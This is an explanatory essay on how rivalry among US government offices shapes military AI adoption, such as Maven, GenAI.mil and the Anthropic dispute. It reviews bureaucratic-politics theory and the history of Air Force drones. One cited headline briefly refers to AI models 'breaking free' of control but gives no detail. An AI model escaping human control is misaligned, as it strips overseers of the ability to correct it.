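# How interagency rivalry shapes government decisions on military and security AI

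## The offices and decisions involved

Interagency rivalry is competition among the offices of one government over money, authority and policy. It matters for military and security AI because no single office makes all the decisions. One office requests a system, another grants the money, and others sign the contract, check that the system is legal and decide whether to use it in a war. Bureaucratic politics is the view that a government's actions result from bargaining among officials, whose aims depend partly on the office they hold.

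Most of the documented cases come from the United States. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has more than 2.8 million servicemembers and civilians at over 4,800 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). President Trump gave the department a second name, the Department of War, by executive order in 2025. Only Congress can change the legal name, so both names are in use.

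### What the systems do today

The AI system with the largest role in current fighting is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines intelligence and data from many sources for commanders and helps them find and choose targets faster. Maven's developers started in 2017 with computer vision, which identifies objects in images, and recently added frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. The official estimated that operators could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after Anthropic's model Claude was added.

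American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. That is far below the 5,000, so the software probably did not limit the pace. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, adds that the bombing has not brought strategic success. Demand for Maven rose anyway. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September.

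GenAI.mil is a Pentagon chat portal for office work, and it handles sensitive but unclassified material. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 to more than three million military members, civilian employees and contractors, at first with Google's Gemini models. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

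Classified networks run under separate arrangements. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on those networks for "lawful operational use" (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Anthropic was not included because it had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's models out of classified systems. An under secretary told reporters that about 90 percent of that work had moved to other companies' models by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

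Drones are less autonomous than the term "killer robots" suggests. Steckler finds that every unmanned system in the Ukraine war still needs at least one human pilot, and some need a crew. AI helps to recognize targets, navigate when jamming blocks GPS, and guide a drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has already selected. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

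### Five decisions

Military adoption of an AI system like Maven involves at least five decisions, which different people make at different times.

The decision to fund a system is split between the executive branch, which proposes a budget, and Congress, which appropriates the money. A sponsor, the office that wants a capability and argues for it, most wants a program of record, which has its own budget line and so a secure place in later budgets. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported a Pentagon official's complaint in October 2022 that Congress had held up Maven's move to new owners. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered Pentagon and military leaders to make the Maven Smart System a program of record before the fiscal year ended on September 30.

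**To buy.** This decision settles the product, the seller and the terms. The office that launches a program does not necessarily make the decision. Under Replicator, a 2023 initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, the Secretary's staff set the goal but had no budget line for it. The money came through the armed services, and a committee of their officers picked the aircraft. By the deadline the program had delivered only hundreds of drones, and both this divided control and weak American drone manufacturing were to blame. The terms can matter as much as the product. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, obtained records showing that the military wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates".

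Before anyone may use a system, reviewing offices judge whether it is lawful, secure enough for the network and properly tested. Collecting these approvals is called clearance, and it gives each reviewer a chance to delay or block the system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the working group that advises senior reviewers on autonomous weapons has officials from seven offices, including the general counsel, the AI office and the director of operational testing.

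In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Department of War (2026) strategy memorandum that created the board lists testing, security approvals and contracting among the "blockers" to eliminate. A reviewer whose role is set by statute is therefore much harder to bypass than one whose role rests on department policy.

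Commanders decide whether to deploy a permitted system in an operation. A defense official told Steckler that during the Navy's 2024 engagements with Yemen's Houthi militants, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The system already had funding and a buyer.

A decision to **restrict** takes a capability away or narrows its use. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress barred the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though the Secretary may grant waivers case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Pentagon restricted its own use of AI when it removed Anthropic's models. Maven's users lost Claude because of a dispute over contract terms that had little to do with how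 well it handled targets.

### What each office is praised and blamed for

The armed services (Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) recruit, train and equip forces but do not direct them in war. Their leaders earn credit for a ready force and for large programs that survive each year's budget. Accidents and cost overruns count against them. Steckler argues that promotion rewards officers for avoiding failure more than for unexpected success, which would make them wary of unproven machines. Yet the services also push AI. The Marine Corps widened its Maven licenses from October 1, 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the U.S. Navy has a strategy for an "AI-first" fleet. Neither step obliges a service to give up a ship or an aircraft, which may be why they were easy to take.

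The eleven combatant commands fight with forces that the services supply. Seven cover regions of the world or space, and four cover functions such as transport or cyber operations. A commander's reputation depends on the current operation, so commands want tools immediately and care less about who will maintain them in ten years. During the Iran war, technical specialists sat beside Transportation Command staff and built dozens of trial apps with them, according to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026).

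Commanders also answer for what goes wrong. The military is formally investigating an airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed over 175 children and teachers. Central Command, which ran the campaign, has to answer questions about the strike regardless of what software its staff used.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense sets policy and settles disputes among the other offices. It includes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon formed in 2021–22 and renamed the Super Intelligence Office in fall 2026. These officials' standing depends on the Secretary's priorities, and Hegseth has made clear that he wants speed. In the January memorandum, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told the AI office to measure the speed of deployment and to base future resources mainly on how much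 people use a system and what it does for the mission.

An office under those orders gains far more by publishing user counts than by finding a reason to wait. Such counts should be read with caution. The May announcement credited GenAI.mil users with "hundreds of thousands of agents", programs that carry out tasks on their own. In September an official with access to the portal told Vincent, "I can't build agents", and said that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The announcement and the official may have meant different things by "agents". Blame is also hard to assign when nobody outside knows who is in charge. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm in November who runs the Maven program, and that the renamed office's website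 listed only two officials.

Military lawyers advise commanders on the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, while civilian lawyers under the general counsel review weapons and policies. Lawyers get little credit for preventing unlawful strikes, but people notice delays. Pilots have described waiting five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Hegseth has publicly complained of "overbearing rules of engagement".

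Federal law requires operational testers to find out whether a weapon works for ordinary troops in realistic combat conditions. Testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, according to an estimate by the research organization RAND that Steckler cites. The program's manager sees that cost immediately, but the failures that testing prevents would have reached soldiers years later, and testers seldom get credit for preventing them. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth has said that the department now treats barriers in testing and security approval as "operational risks". This puts the blame for slowness on the people who run those checks.

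Intelligence agencies are judged on how well they warn of threats and keep secrets. AI can help them warn by sifting far more images and intercepts than analysts can, but it works best with data that many people share, and each new reader is a risk to a source. Hegseth's memorandum requires anyone in the department who denies the AI office's request for data to justify the denial within seven days, presumably because such denials were common.

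Several offices outside the Pentagon take part in these decisions. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips. Companies complain to it about lost sales, and legislators complain when they find the chips in China. The State Department negotiates with other governments about military AI, approves many arms exports, and is held responsible for disputes with allies. The White House Office of Management and Budget assembles the President's spending request and defends it against agencies that want more money. The National Security Council brings the President together with the main national security officials. Its staff try to settle disputes before they reach the President, and they are blamed when agencies work against each other. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that legislators attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc"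 in August 2026, while the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures.

Congress controls the money and can write any of these rules into law. Its members answer to voters and may care more about jobs at home than a weapon's merits. Members of both parties fought for years to keep building the Littoral Combat Ship, a troubled class of small warship, because it employed thousands of people.

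Congress has mostly demanded information about military AI. The fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of its autonomous weapons policy to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject. The act also requires a committee on the future of AI and a framework for assessing models, which the Institute for Law & AI singles out as important. But Congress has passed no law on how the department uses AI models or how reliable they must be, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Drafts of the next defense act would go further. The House version calls for guidelines on AI that influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's rules are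 more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Individual members of Congress can also write letters, as Senator Warren's office did in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) about the eight classified-network agreements. Members depend on the Pentagon for answers, and in October 2025 Hegseth ordered all department staff to send their communications with Congress through one office. Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, can examine programs and publish its findings but cannot compel an agency to change.

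The table shows what one would expect from these incentives. The last column contains guesses about typical officials to test against the later cases. If an office repeatedly argued against its expected interest, that would be evidence against the idea that officials' positions follow from their jobs.

| Office | What it controls | What it tends to want from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Armed services | Training, equipment and most purchases | Tools that strengthen existing forces; fewer that replace them |
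| Combatant commands | Use of forces in operations | Working tools now, with freedom to choose when to rely on them |
| Secretary of Defense's staff, including the AI office | Department policy, priorities and shared platforms | Fast, visible adoption across the whole department |
| Military and civilian lawyers | Legal advice and legal review | Clear human responsibility and a record of each decision |
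| Operational testers | Tests in realistic conditions and reports on them | Time, data and access before wide use |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret data and the analysis of it | Faster analysis without wider access to sources |
| Commerce Department | Export licenses for chips and other technology | Sales abroad that do not arm rivals |
| State Department | Negotiations and many arms export approvals | Rules that allies accept |
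| Office of Management and Budget | The President's spending request | Savings, and few new permanent programs |
| National Security Council | The agenda and papers for the President's decisions | One policy that the agencies will follow |
| Congress | Appropriations, law and confirmation of senior officials | Military advantage, local jobs and early notice of trouble |
| Government Accountability Office | Audits and published recommendations | Measurable goals and complete records |

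## Bureaucratic politics as an explanation, and its critics

The idea that officials' aims follow from their jobs comes largely from research on the Cold War, especially the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy and a committee of advisers, the ExCom, spent most of a week deciding how to respond before Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) used the crisis to compare three ways of explaining what a government does. His 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*, made the comparison famous, and political scientists have criticized it ever since.

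### Three explanations of one blockade

The most familiar explanation treats a government as a single person. Allison called this the rational actor model, or Model I. The analyst lists the government's goals, its options and the likely result of each, and concludes that the government picked the option that best served its goals. On this view, Kennedy chose a blockade because it showed firmness and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

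Model II explains government action as the product of large organizations following their routines. Leaders can start a routine, but they can't easily rewrite it in a week. When the ExCom considered bombing the missiles, the Air Force had no plan for that, only one for a big air attack to accompany an invasion. Its officers therefore talked about some 500 sorties, though there were only about 40 known missile sites. They had also classified the missiles as mobile, and their commander would not guarantee that a small strike would destroy them all. Civilian experts found the next week that the missiles were not mobile, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

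Model III is bureaucratic politics, or bargaining among officials. Each official pushes for an outcome that serves some mix of the national interest, the office's interest and personal ambition. Allison called this "pulling and hauling".

Outsiders can easily miss the difference between routine and bargaining. Suppose an AI tool waits five months for security approval. The reviewers may be working through a checklist written for older software, or they may be protecting their own product from a competitor's. A new checklist would fix the problem only in the first case.

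Morton Halperin, who worked on policy planning at the Pentagon, the State Department and the National Security Council, gave a fuller account of what organizations want. *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, Halperin, Clapp and Kanter's revised version of his 1974 book, starts from organizational essence, which is the dominant group's view of the organization's core mission and capabilities. Officials fight hardest to protect that essence. They also want a secure budget, freedom to run their own operations, and good morale among career staff.

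These interests can make officials angry about decisions that look generous. Kennedy's first defense budget gave the Air Force about 4 percent more money, but Air Force leaders protested loudly, which puzzled civilians in the Secretary's office. Allison attributed the protest to a fall in the Air Force's share of the total budget, because the service judged itself by its share.

Halperin's best-known example is a 1967 speech in which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained why a missile defense against the Soviet Union would be futile, then announced that the United States would build a small one against China. The decision is baffling as strategy, but it makes more sense as a compromise between McNamara, who wanted no system, and the military chiefs and members of Congress who wanted a large one.

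Allison and Halperin (1972), in *Bureaucratic Politics*, merged the account of routines with the account of bargaining. The bargaining part rests on four premises:

1. Officials' stands follow from their positions.
2. Officials have unequal power, and none has enough to decide everything alone.
3. Action-channels structure the game. An action-channel is the established procedure for a type of decision, which fixes who takes part and in what order.
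4. The outcome is often one that nobody chose.

All four are plausible, and critics have found trouble with each.

### Do jobs predict positions?

The slogan for this premise is "where you stand depends on where you sit". Allison thought it worked best for budgets and weapons purchases. His example was the late-1940s dispute over the B-36, a long-range Air Force bomber that competed with the Navy for money and a nuclear role. Predictably, Admiral Arthur Radford testified that the plane was "a bad gamble with national security", while Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington said it could destroy targets that ground armies might need years to reach.

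The bureaucratic explanation fits the Cuban missile crisis much less well. The uniformed military did urge force, but McNamara, who ran the Pentagon, at first favored diplomacy. Stephen Krasner pointed out in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that several of the most influential advisers had no department to defend. Robert Kennedy was there as the President's brother, and Dean Acheson was a retired Secretary of State. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy while the Secretary of State defended the military.

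Allison answered that people bring "baggage" to their jobs, including convictions, old commitments and personal style. This is surely true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because theorists can attribute a general's support for bombing to the job and attribute any opposition to the general's baggage. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) complained that Allison had put so many variables into the bargaining model that almost no evidence could count against it.

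They also separated two reasons for disagreement that Allison had run together. Officials may have different goals, or different beliefs about how to reach the same goal. People with different goals bargain, while those who differ only in their beliefs can try to persuade each other, and evidence may settle the matter. In military AI, for example, a good field trial could end an argument between a program manager who thinks a targeting tool works and a tester who thinks it doesn't, but it would not do so if the manager mainly needs the program to survive the next budget.

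### A test on the US Navy

In *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, Edward Rhodes (1994) chose a case so favorable to the theory that a failure there would count heavily against it. The case was the mix of ships and aircraft that the US Navy buys. Naval officers are aviators, submariners or surface sailors, and insiders call these communities unions. The unions compete for money and promotions. According to one Navy Secretary's memoir, a service chief who was a submariner got 80 percent of the eligible submariners promoted to captain, while only about half of the eligible aviators and surface sailors were promoted.

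The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's service chief, has the main say over its mix of forces. Presidents have mostly ignored that mix. Rhodes searched documents in Lyndon Johnson's presidential library and found no sign that Johnson had considered the overall shape of the fleet, though many of its ships were about to become obsolete at about the same time. Participants also said openly that the chief's background mattered. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who became chief in 1970, claimed in his memoirs to have corrected his three predecessors' overemphasis on aviation.

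Rhodes calculated the share of the Navy's procurement budget, excluding the Marine Corps, that went to aircraft in each fiscal year from 1956 to 1988. Because new chiefs take over in July or August, he assigned to each chief the budget that went to Congress the following winter. He then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate the separate effects of four factors on the aircraft share: whether the chief was an aviator, whether the chief was a submariner, whether the country was at war, and the passage of time.

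Only time had a statistically significant effect, with the aircraft share drifting down over the decades regardless of who was in charge. The data did not support Zumwalt's claim either. Aircraft received an average share of 34.5 percent under Zumwalt and 35.5 percent under his three predecessors, a gap far smaller than the ordinary variation from year to year. The share was 31.6 percent under his immediate predecessor, Thomas Moorer, so aircraft did slightly better under Zumwalt, a surface sailor, than under Moorer, an aviator.

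Rhodes repeated the test with the tonnage of new ships for fiscal years 1953 to 1988. The Navy built more amphibious and mine warfare ships during the Korean and Vietnam wars. It did not build more submarines when submariners were in charge, and if anything built fewer. It also built fewer surface warships under submariners, which looked like rivalry, but Rhodes attributed this mostly to wartime needs and a long decline in surface building. A third test followed the makeup of the commissioned fleet from 1950 to 1986. He concluded overall that knowing who held power, and what their interests were, did not help to predict what the Navy got.

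Rhodes thought ideas explained the Navy's forces better than rivalry among its unions did. Officers and civilians largely shared the view of Alfred Thayer Mahan, a late nineteenth-century American naval historian, that a navy exists to destroy or contain the enemy's main fleet. Rhodes could account for shifts in those forces by how strongly people held such ideas at the time, without considering which union was dominant.

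Rhodes's findings are the best quantitative evidence against the theory, and they should lower confidence in explanations that rest only on an official's background, such as an admiral having been a pilot. But Rhodes compared rivals inside one service, so an interest that all three unions shared, such as keeping money away from the Air Force, would not show up. Stable shares might also reflect an agreement that gives each union its usual portion regardless of who is chief. Allison had described such agreements as a way for organizations to avoid uncertainty.

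The share of money for aircraft is also a coarse measure, because two budgets with the same share could fund very different aircraft, including many drones or none. James Lebovic similarly complained in *Riding Waves or Making Waves?* that the usual budget models were so aggregated that they left out the politics. His study of the 1981–1993 budgets separated spending by service and type of weapon.

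Ideas and interests are also hard to separate. Allison noted that career officials sincerely come to believe that the health of their organization is vital to the country. Hegseth's view that moving too slowly on AI is riskier than imperfect alignment is an idea, but it also favors the offices that distribute AI tools. If Rhodes is right, people who want more testing should spend less effort on who holds which post and more on changing that view.

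### Why would a president bargain?

Krasner's main objection was that the bureaucratic politics model understates the President's power. The President appoints the heads of the big departments and can fire them, so they tend to share the President's outlook from the start. The President also shapes the action-channels, the most important of which is direct access to the President, and can use budgets, public praise and new assignments to influence what a department sees as its interest. Krasner concluded that agencies make policy for themselves only when the President isn't paying attention, and that blaming "the machine" excuses elected leaders too easily. In his view, Presidents Kennedy and Johnson chose the war in Vietnam, and voters were entitled to hold them responsible for it.

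Robert Art added in a 1973 critique that senior officials often agree from the outset. In the decisions to intervene in Korea and the Dominican Republic, they unanimously supported using force once they saw that nothing less would work. When advisers do split, the President has more room to choose, since any choice will have some supporters. Art conceded that on what he called "bread and butter issues", such as budgets, agencies will probably get their way if neither the President nor the relevant members of Congress care much. Rhodes later tested the theory in this area, which makes the Navy's results harder to reconcile with it.

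Bendor and Hammond asked why a president would bargain with people who have to take orders, and found two good answers. The first is that subordinates may have allies outside the executive branch. A general whose program employs thousands of people in a committee chair's district is formally a subordinate, but in practice is someone to negotiate with. The executive branch also depends on Congress for money. Deputy Secretary Feinberg could order the Maven Smart System into the budget as a program of record, but only Congress can fund it.

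Subordinates may also be able to bargain with a president because they know more about what is going wrong, what the options are and how faithfully orders are being carried out. But Bendor and Hammond doubted that this leads to bargaining. An official who profits from the boss's ignorance does better to keep quiet, because openly trying to bargain would alert the boss. Presidents can also reduce their disadvantage by hearing from several sources. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, which compared several models of how presidents and subordinates make policy and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the President and top aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it.

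Allison's and Krasner's views are closer on this point than they seem. A president can win almost any single dispute with an agency by spending enough time on it, but has time for only a small share of them. A president may care a great deal about how fast the Pentagon adopts AI and still never see the test plan for a targeting tool.

### Did nobody choose the blockade?

Bendor and Hammond found no support in Allison's own evidence for the claim that the blockade, like other government actions, was an outcome nobody intended. Kennedy and his closest advisers favored the blockade, and they did not arrive at it by trading concessions. Paul Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, noted that Kennedy attended little of the ExCom's debate. The president spent Wednesday, October 17, campaigning in Connecticut and stayed away from the committee on Thursday until the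 evening, when he told its members what he had decided.

Hoyt proposed limiting the theory to cases where a group makes the decision, no single member's opinion is enough to settle it, and the members disagree. In the missile crisis, one member's opinion was enough, so Allison had picked a poor case. Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the 1999 edition of Allison's book, written with Philip Zelikow, still did not explain the crisis.

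David Welch offered a milder reading of Allison in 1992, in which the players may all be rational but their bargaining leads the government to a different decision than a single rational actor would have made. Checking this requires knowing what the single actor would have decided, and people can argue about that indefinitely.

Researchers can sometimes at least measure how much rivalry contributed. Ten days passed between the decision to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles. Allison blamed the delay on rivalry between the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency, which both wanted to run the flights. Krasner pointed out that a flight on October 9 had failed because the plane's engine cut out, and that bad weather then caused further delay. That left only about five days attributable to the rivalry, though five days could still have mattered a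 great deal that month.

The theory is better at explaining how decisions are carried out than how leaders make them. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison inferred from where sailors boarded the first ship that the Navy had not moved the line, though he admitted that parts of his account were speculative. The Navy also used the blockade to practice hunting submarines, and was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while Kennedy and his advisers were unaware of any contact with Soviet vessels. Krasner, who rejected most of Allison's argument, found this part convincing. Kennedy could not fully control the Navy's ships even though he was giving the crisis nearly all of his time.

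### Vetoes and default rules

Bendor and Hammond thought it odd that a theory of politics inside a hierarchy had so little to say about the hierarchy. Allison mentions action-channels but doesn't explain how one channel would produce a different result from another. Bendor and Hammond drew on an earlier study by Warner Schilling of plans to reorganize the armed forces after the Second World War. One plan would have replaced the services with commands for all-out war, limited war and continental defense. It would have moved the argument between the Air Force and the Navy over whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea into the all-out war command, where one commander could settle it. The Air Force's internal argument about tactical and strategic aircraft would have become a dispute between two commands. The plan would therefore have changed which questions reached the top, even with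 the same officers holding the same opinions.

An invented example shows how much the procedure can matter. Three offices have to agree on how much an armed drone may do by itself, on a scale from 1 (a person controls everything) to 10 (the drone picks and attacks its own targets). The lawyers prefer level 2, an armed service prefers 6, and the AI office prefers 9. Of any two levels, each office prefers the one closer to its own number. The present rule is 3, and it stays in force unless the offices agree on something else.

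Suppose all three hold vetoes. The lawyers would accept a change only to a level between 1 and 3, because only those levels are closer to 2 than the present rule is. The service and the AI office would both refuse to go below 3. No change is acceptable to all three, so the rule stays at 3. That level is nobody's favorite, so a modest version of the claim that nobody chose the outcome still holds.

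Without the lawyers' veto, the service will accept anything between 3 and 9, because all of those levels are closer than 3 to its preferred level of 6. The AI office will accept anything above 3. Both gain by moving up to 6 from any lower level, or down to 9 from any higher one, so they settle somewhere between 6 and 9. The exact level depends on who drafts the proposal. If the service drafts it and the AI office can only accept or reject it, the service can get 6. If the AI office drafts it on the same terms, it can get a level just short of 9, because the service prefers that to staying at 3.

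The default rule, which applies if the offices fail to agree, has just as much influence. Suppose the default is 10, because anything the department has not forbidden is allowed, and all three offices have their vetoes back. The lawyers and the service would now accept almost any reduction. But the AI office has no reason to accept a level below 8, since 10 is only one step from its favorite, so the offices settle between 8 and 9. The lawyers' veto doesn't help them here, because blocking an agreement leaves the level at 10.

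| Default rule | Offices with a veto | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | All three | Stays at 3 |
| 3 | Service and AI office | Between 6 and 9 |
| 5 | Service and AI office | Between 6 and 7 |
| 8 | All three | Stays at 8 |
| 10 | All three | Between 8 and 9 |
| 10 | Service and AI office | Between 8 and 9 |

The default also affects bargaining between the two offices that want more autonomy, as the row for a default of 5 shows. The service dislikes a default of 3 enough to accept nearly 9, but it is fairly content with a default of 5 and will refuse anything above 7.

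Real offices can escape these results. The service might offer the lawyers something on another subject, such as more staff, in return for a higher level. A Secretary who prefers 7 can impose it. The offices may also be wrong about where the others stand. Still, the example suggests checking who holds a veto in an actual procedure and what the default is. Where Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive a requirement, for instance, the reviewing office no longer has a real veto. A rule that treated a reviewer's silence as approval would keep the veto but change the default, and it would probably draw less attention. For a safety advocate, a default that forbids use until someone has tested the system may be more useful than a seat on the committee.

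### When rivalry should matter for AI

Andrew Imbrie, a former State Department official then at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019). He accepted much of the criticism and gave four conditions under which rivalry matters.

Imbrie argued that rivalry matters less in a crisis because the public rallies behind the President and agencies defer. In 2019 the United States and China were competing over AI but faced no emergency, so he expected agencies to have a large say. The 2026 war with Iran is closer to the kind of crisis he meant. But the Navy's conduct of the blockade during the Cuban missile crisis does not look like deference, which is a reason for caution about his argument. Krasner himself allowed that a president in a hurry may have to accept whatever options the agencies have ready.

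Influence also depends on the stage of a decision. Leaders have the most when they set the agenda and when they choose among options. Agencies have the most when they draft those options and when they carry out the choice, which they can do quickly or slowly. About 20 countries had published AI strategies by 2019, so Imbrie thought that leaders had set the agenda and that the agencies' stage had begun. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum set the agenda again, and this theory predicts the most trouble in the drafting of contracts and test standards that follows.

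Imbrie also expected more rivalry when career employees make the decisions than when political appointees do, since career staff take a longer view. He thought career experts would be central to AI because most leaders understood it poorly. Of his predictions, this one has held up least well. Political appointees now push AI from the top of the Pentagon, and much of the expertise is in companies. But appointees also have careers and budgets to protect, and Imbrie's condition does little to explain rivalry among them.

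Finally, rivalry matters less in decisions about the use of force, which get a president's attention, than in decisions about dividing scarce money. AI was a question of money in 2019, when the Pentagon planned to spend less than $1 billion on it in its 2020 budget. As an example of resistance, Imbrie cited the Navy's decision not to make the X-47B, an experimental drone, a program of record. He expected similar resistance in China, where ministries and state-owned firms also guard their turf. McBride wrote in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (2025) that discussions of the AI race still neglected bureaucracy.

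Targeting software falls partly on each side of that line. A president decides to go to war and commanders choose the targets, but the software that shows them possible targets came out of months of decisions about money, contracts and approvals that few senior people were watching.

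## Organizational identity: why the services wanted some drones and not others

The armed services have spent more than sixty years deciding how far to trust uncrewed aircraft, so drones offer a longer record than AI does of what a service will accept. A popular explanation of that record, that the pilots who ran the Air Force kept out machines that threatened their jobs, gets a good deal wrong. It is a simple application of Halperin's idea of organizational essence.

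Leaders who are protecting their organization's essence will spend heavily on something new if it does the core job better. They will neglect a funded program that does not seem to be part of that job, though they may hold on to it to keep it from a rival. By contrast, an agency that only wanted a bigger budget would accept any program that came with money, and one that simply disliked change would turn down anything new, whoever paid for it.

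The Air Force's response to nuclear missiles shows how hard it can be to define a service's identity. In 1962 Defense Secretary McNamara called for retiring almost all of the service's 700 B-52 bombers in favor of intercontinental missiles. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard 2010) points out that no drone has ever threatened pilots so directly, yet bomber generals developed and improved those missiles throughout the Cold War. In the 1970s the Air Force fought the air-launched cruise missile because it competed with the planned B-1 bomber. Civilians had to force it through, and President Carter cancelled the B-1 in favor of older bombers that would carry the new missile. Both missiles fit the Air Force's core mission if that mission was delivering nuclear weapons, but neither did if it was flying bombers, so an analyst who picks the definition afterwards can explain either result.

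Thomas Ehrhard, a retired Air Force colonel, based his study on declassified documents and interviews. When it came out, he was special assistant to the Air Force's chief of staff, and his publisher was an institute that the Air Force Association had founded to promote air power. His account of events is therefore more trustworthy than his judgments about the service's motives.

### Secret money

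In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Soviet government put the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, on trial. A drone would have had no pilot to capture and try. The Air Force's leaders, under General Curtis LeMay, approved a $70 million contract for a reconnaissance drone called Red Wagon. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's civilian director of research, blocked the money over the Air Force's objections because he wanted to spend it on a fast crewed spy plane that the CIA was developing.

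The Kennedy administration created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) in 1961 to coordinate the spy satellites and spy planes of several agencies. The NRO paid a small Air Force office called Big Safari to turn a jet-powered target drone into a camera carrier. The result, later known as Lightning Bug, was ready 91 days after the contract. Finding a command to operate it was harder. The head of Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters, "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft", according to the officer who briefed him. Several offices at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, also declined before its director of operations accepted the drone on the spot.

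The drones nearly flew their first mission during the Cuban missile crisis. The NRO's director ordered a flight over the island, but LeMay had the mission stopped when the launch plane was already taxiing. The Air Force had only two of the drones, and its officers did not want to reveal them over Cuba because they hoped to use them over the Soviet Union.

Air Force crews flew more than 3,500 drone missions in the Vietnam War, including some considered too dangerous to assign to a pilot. In February 1966, a drone over North Vietnam served as bait for a Soviet-made missile. It transmitted the missile's guidance and detonation signals until the missile destroyed it, and American engineers used the data to build jammers. During the heaviest bombing of December 1972, under thick monsoon cloud, drones flew 77 missions to photograph the damage, while crewed jets flew 12. Over the whole year, however,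 drones flew only 12 percent of reconnaissance missions.

Very little of the money for drones came from the Air Force's own budget. Ehrhard calculates that intelligence budgets paid for more than 40 percent of all American drone investment between 1960 and 2000, twice as much as the next largest source. He compares the National Reconnaissance Office to a rich uncle. It paid for risks the Air Force might never have taken, but this also meant few Air Force officers had to defend drones in a budget fight or risk their careers on them.

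### Ten years to win the drones, three to lose them

By the late 1960s, fighter commanders wanted the drones they had once refused, mainly because Strategic Air Command controlled the flights and answered requests too slowly. The two sides argued about it for a decade.

Some senior pilots changed their minds about drones. In the mid-1960s General John Ryan cared so little about the secret drones that, when LeMay ordered him to see them, he flew to Florida, touched one and flew home. He later watched them work in Vietnam, and after becoming chief of staff in 1969 he directed a large expansion of the drone program. By 1974 the Air Force accounted for 97 percent of the drone research money requested by the services and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

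Tactical Air Command finally won control of drones in 1976. By 1979, all of its drone programs had ended and the Air Force had disbanded the unit that flew them.

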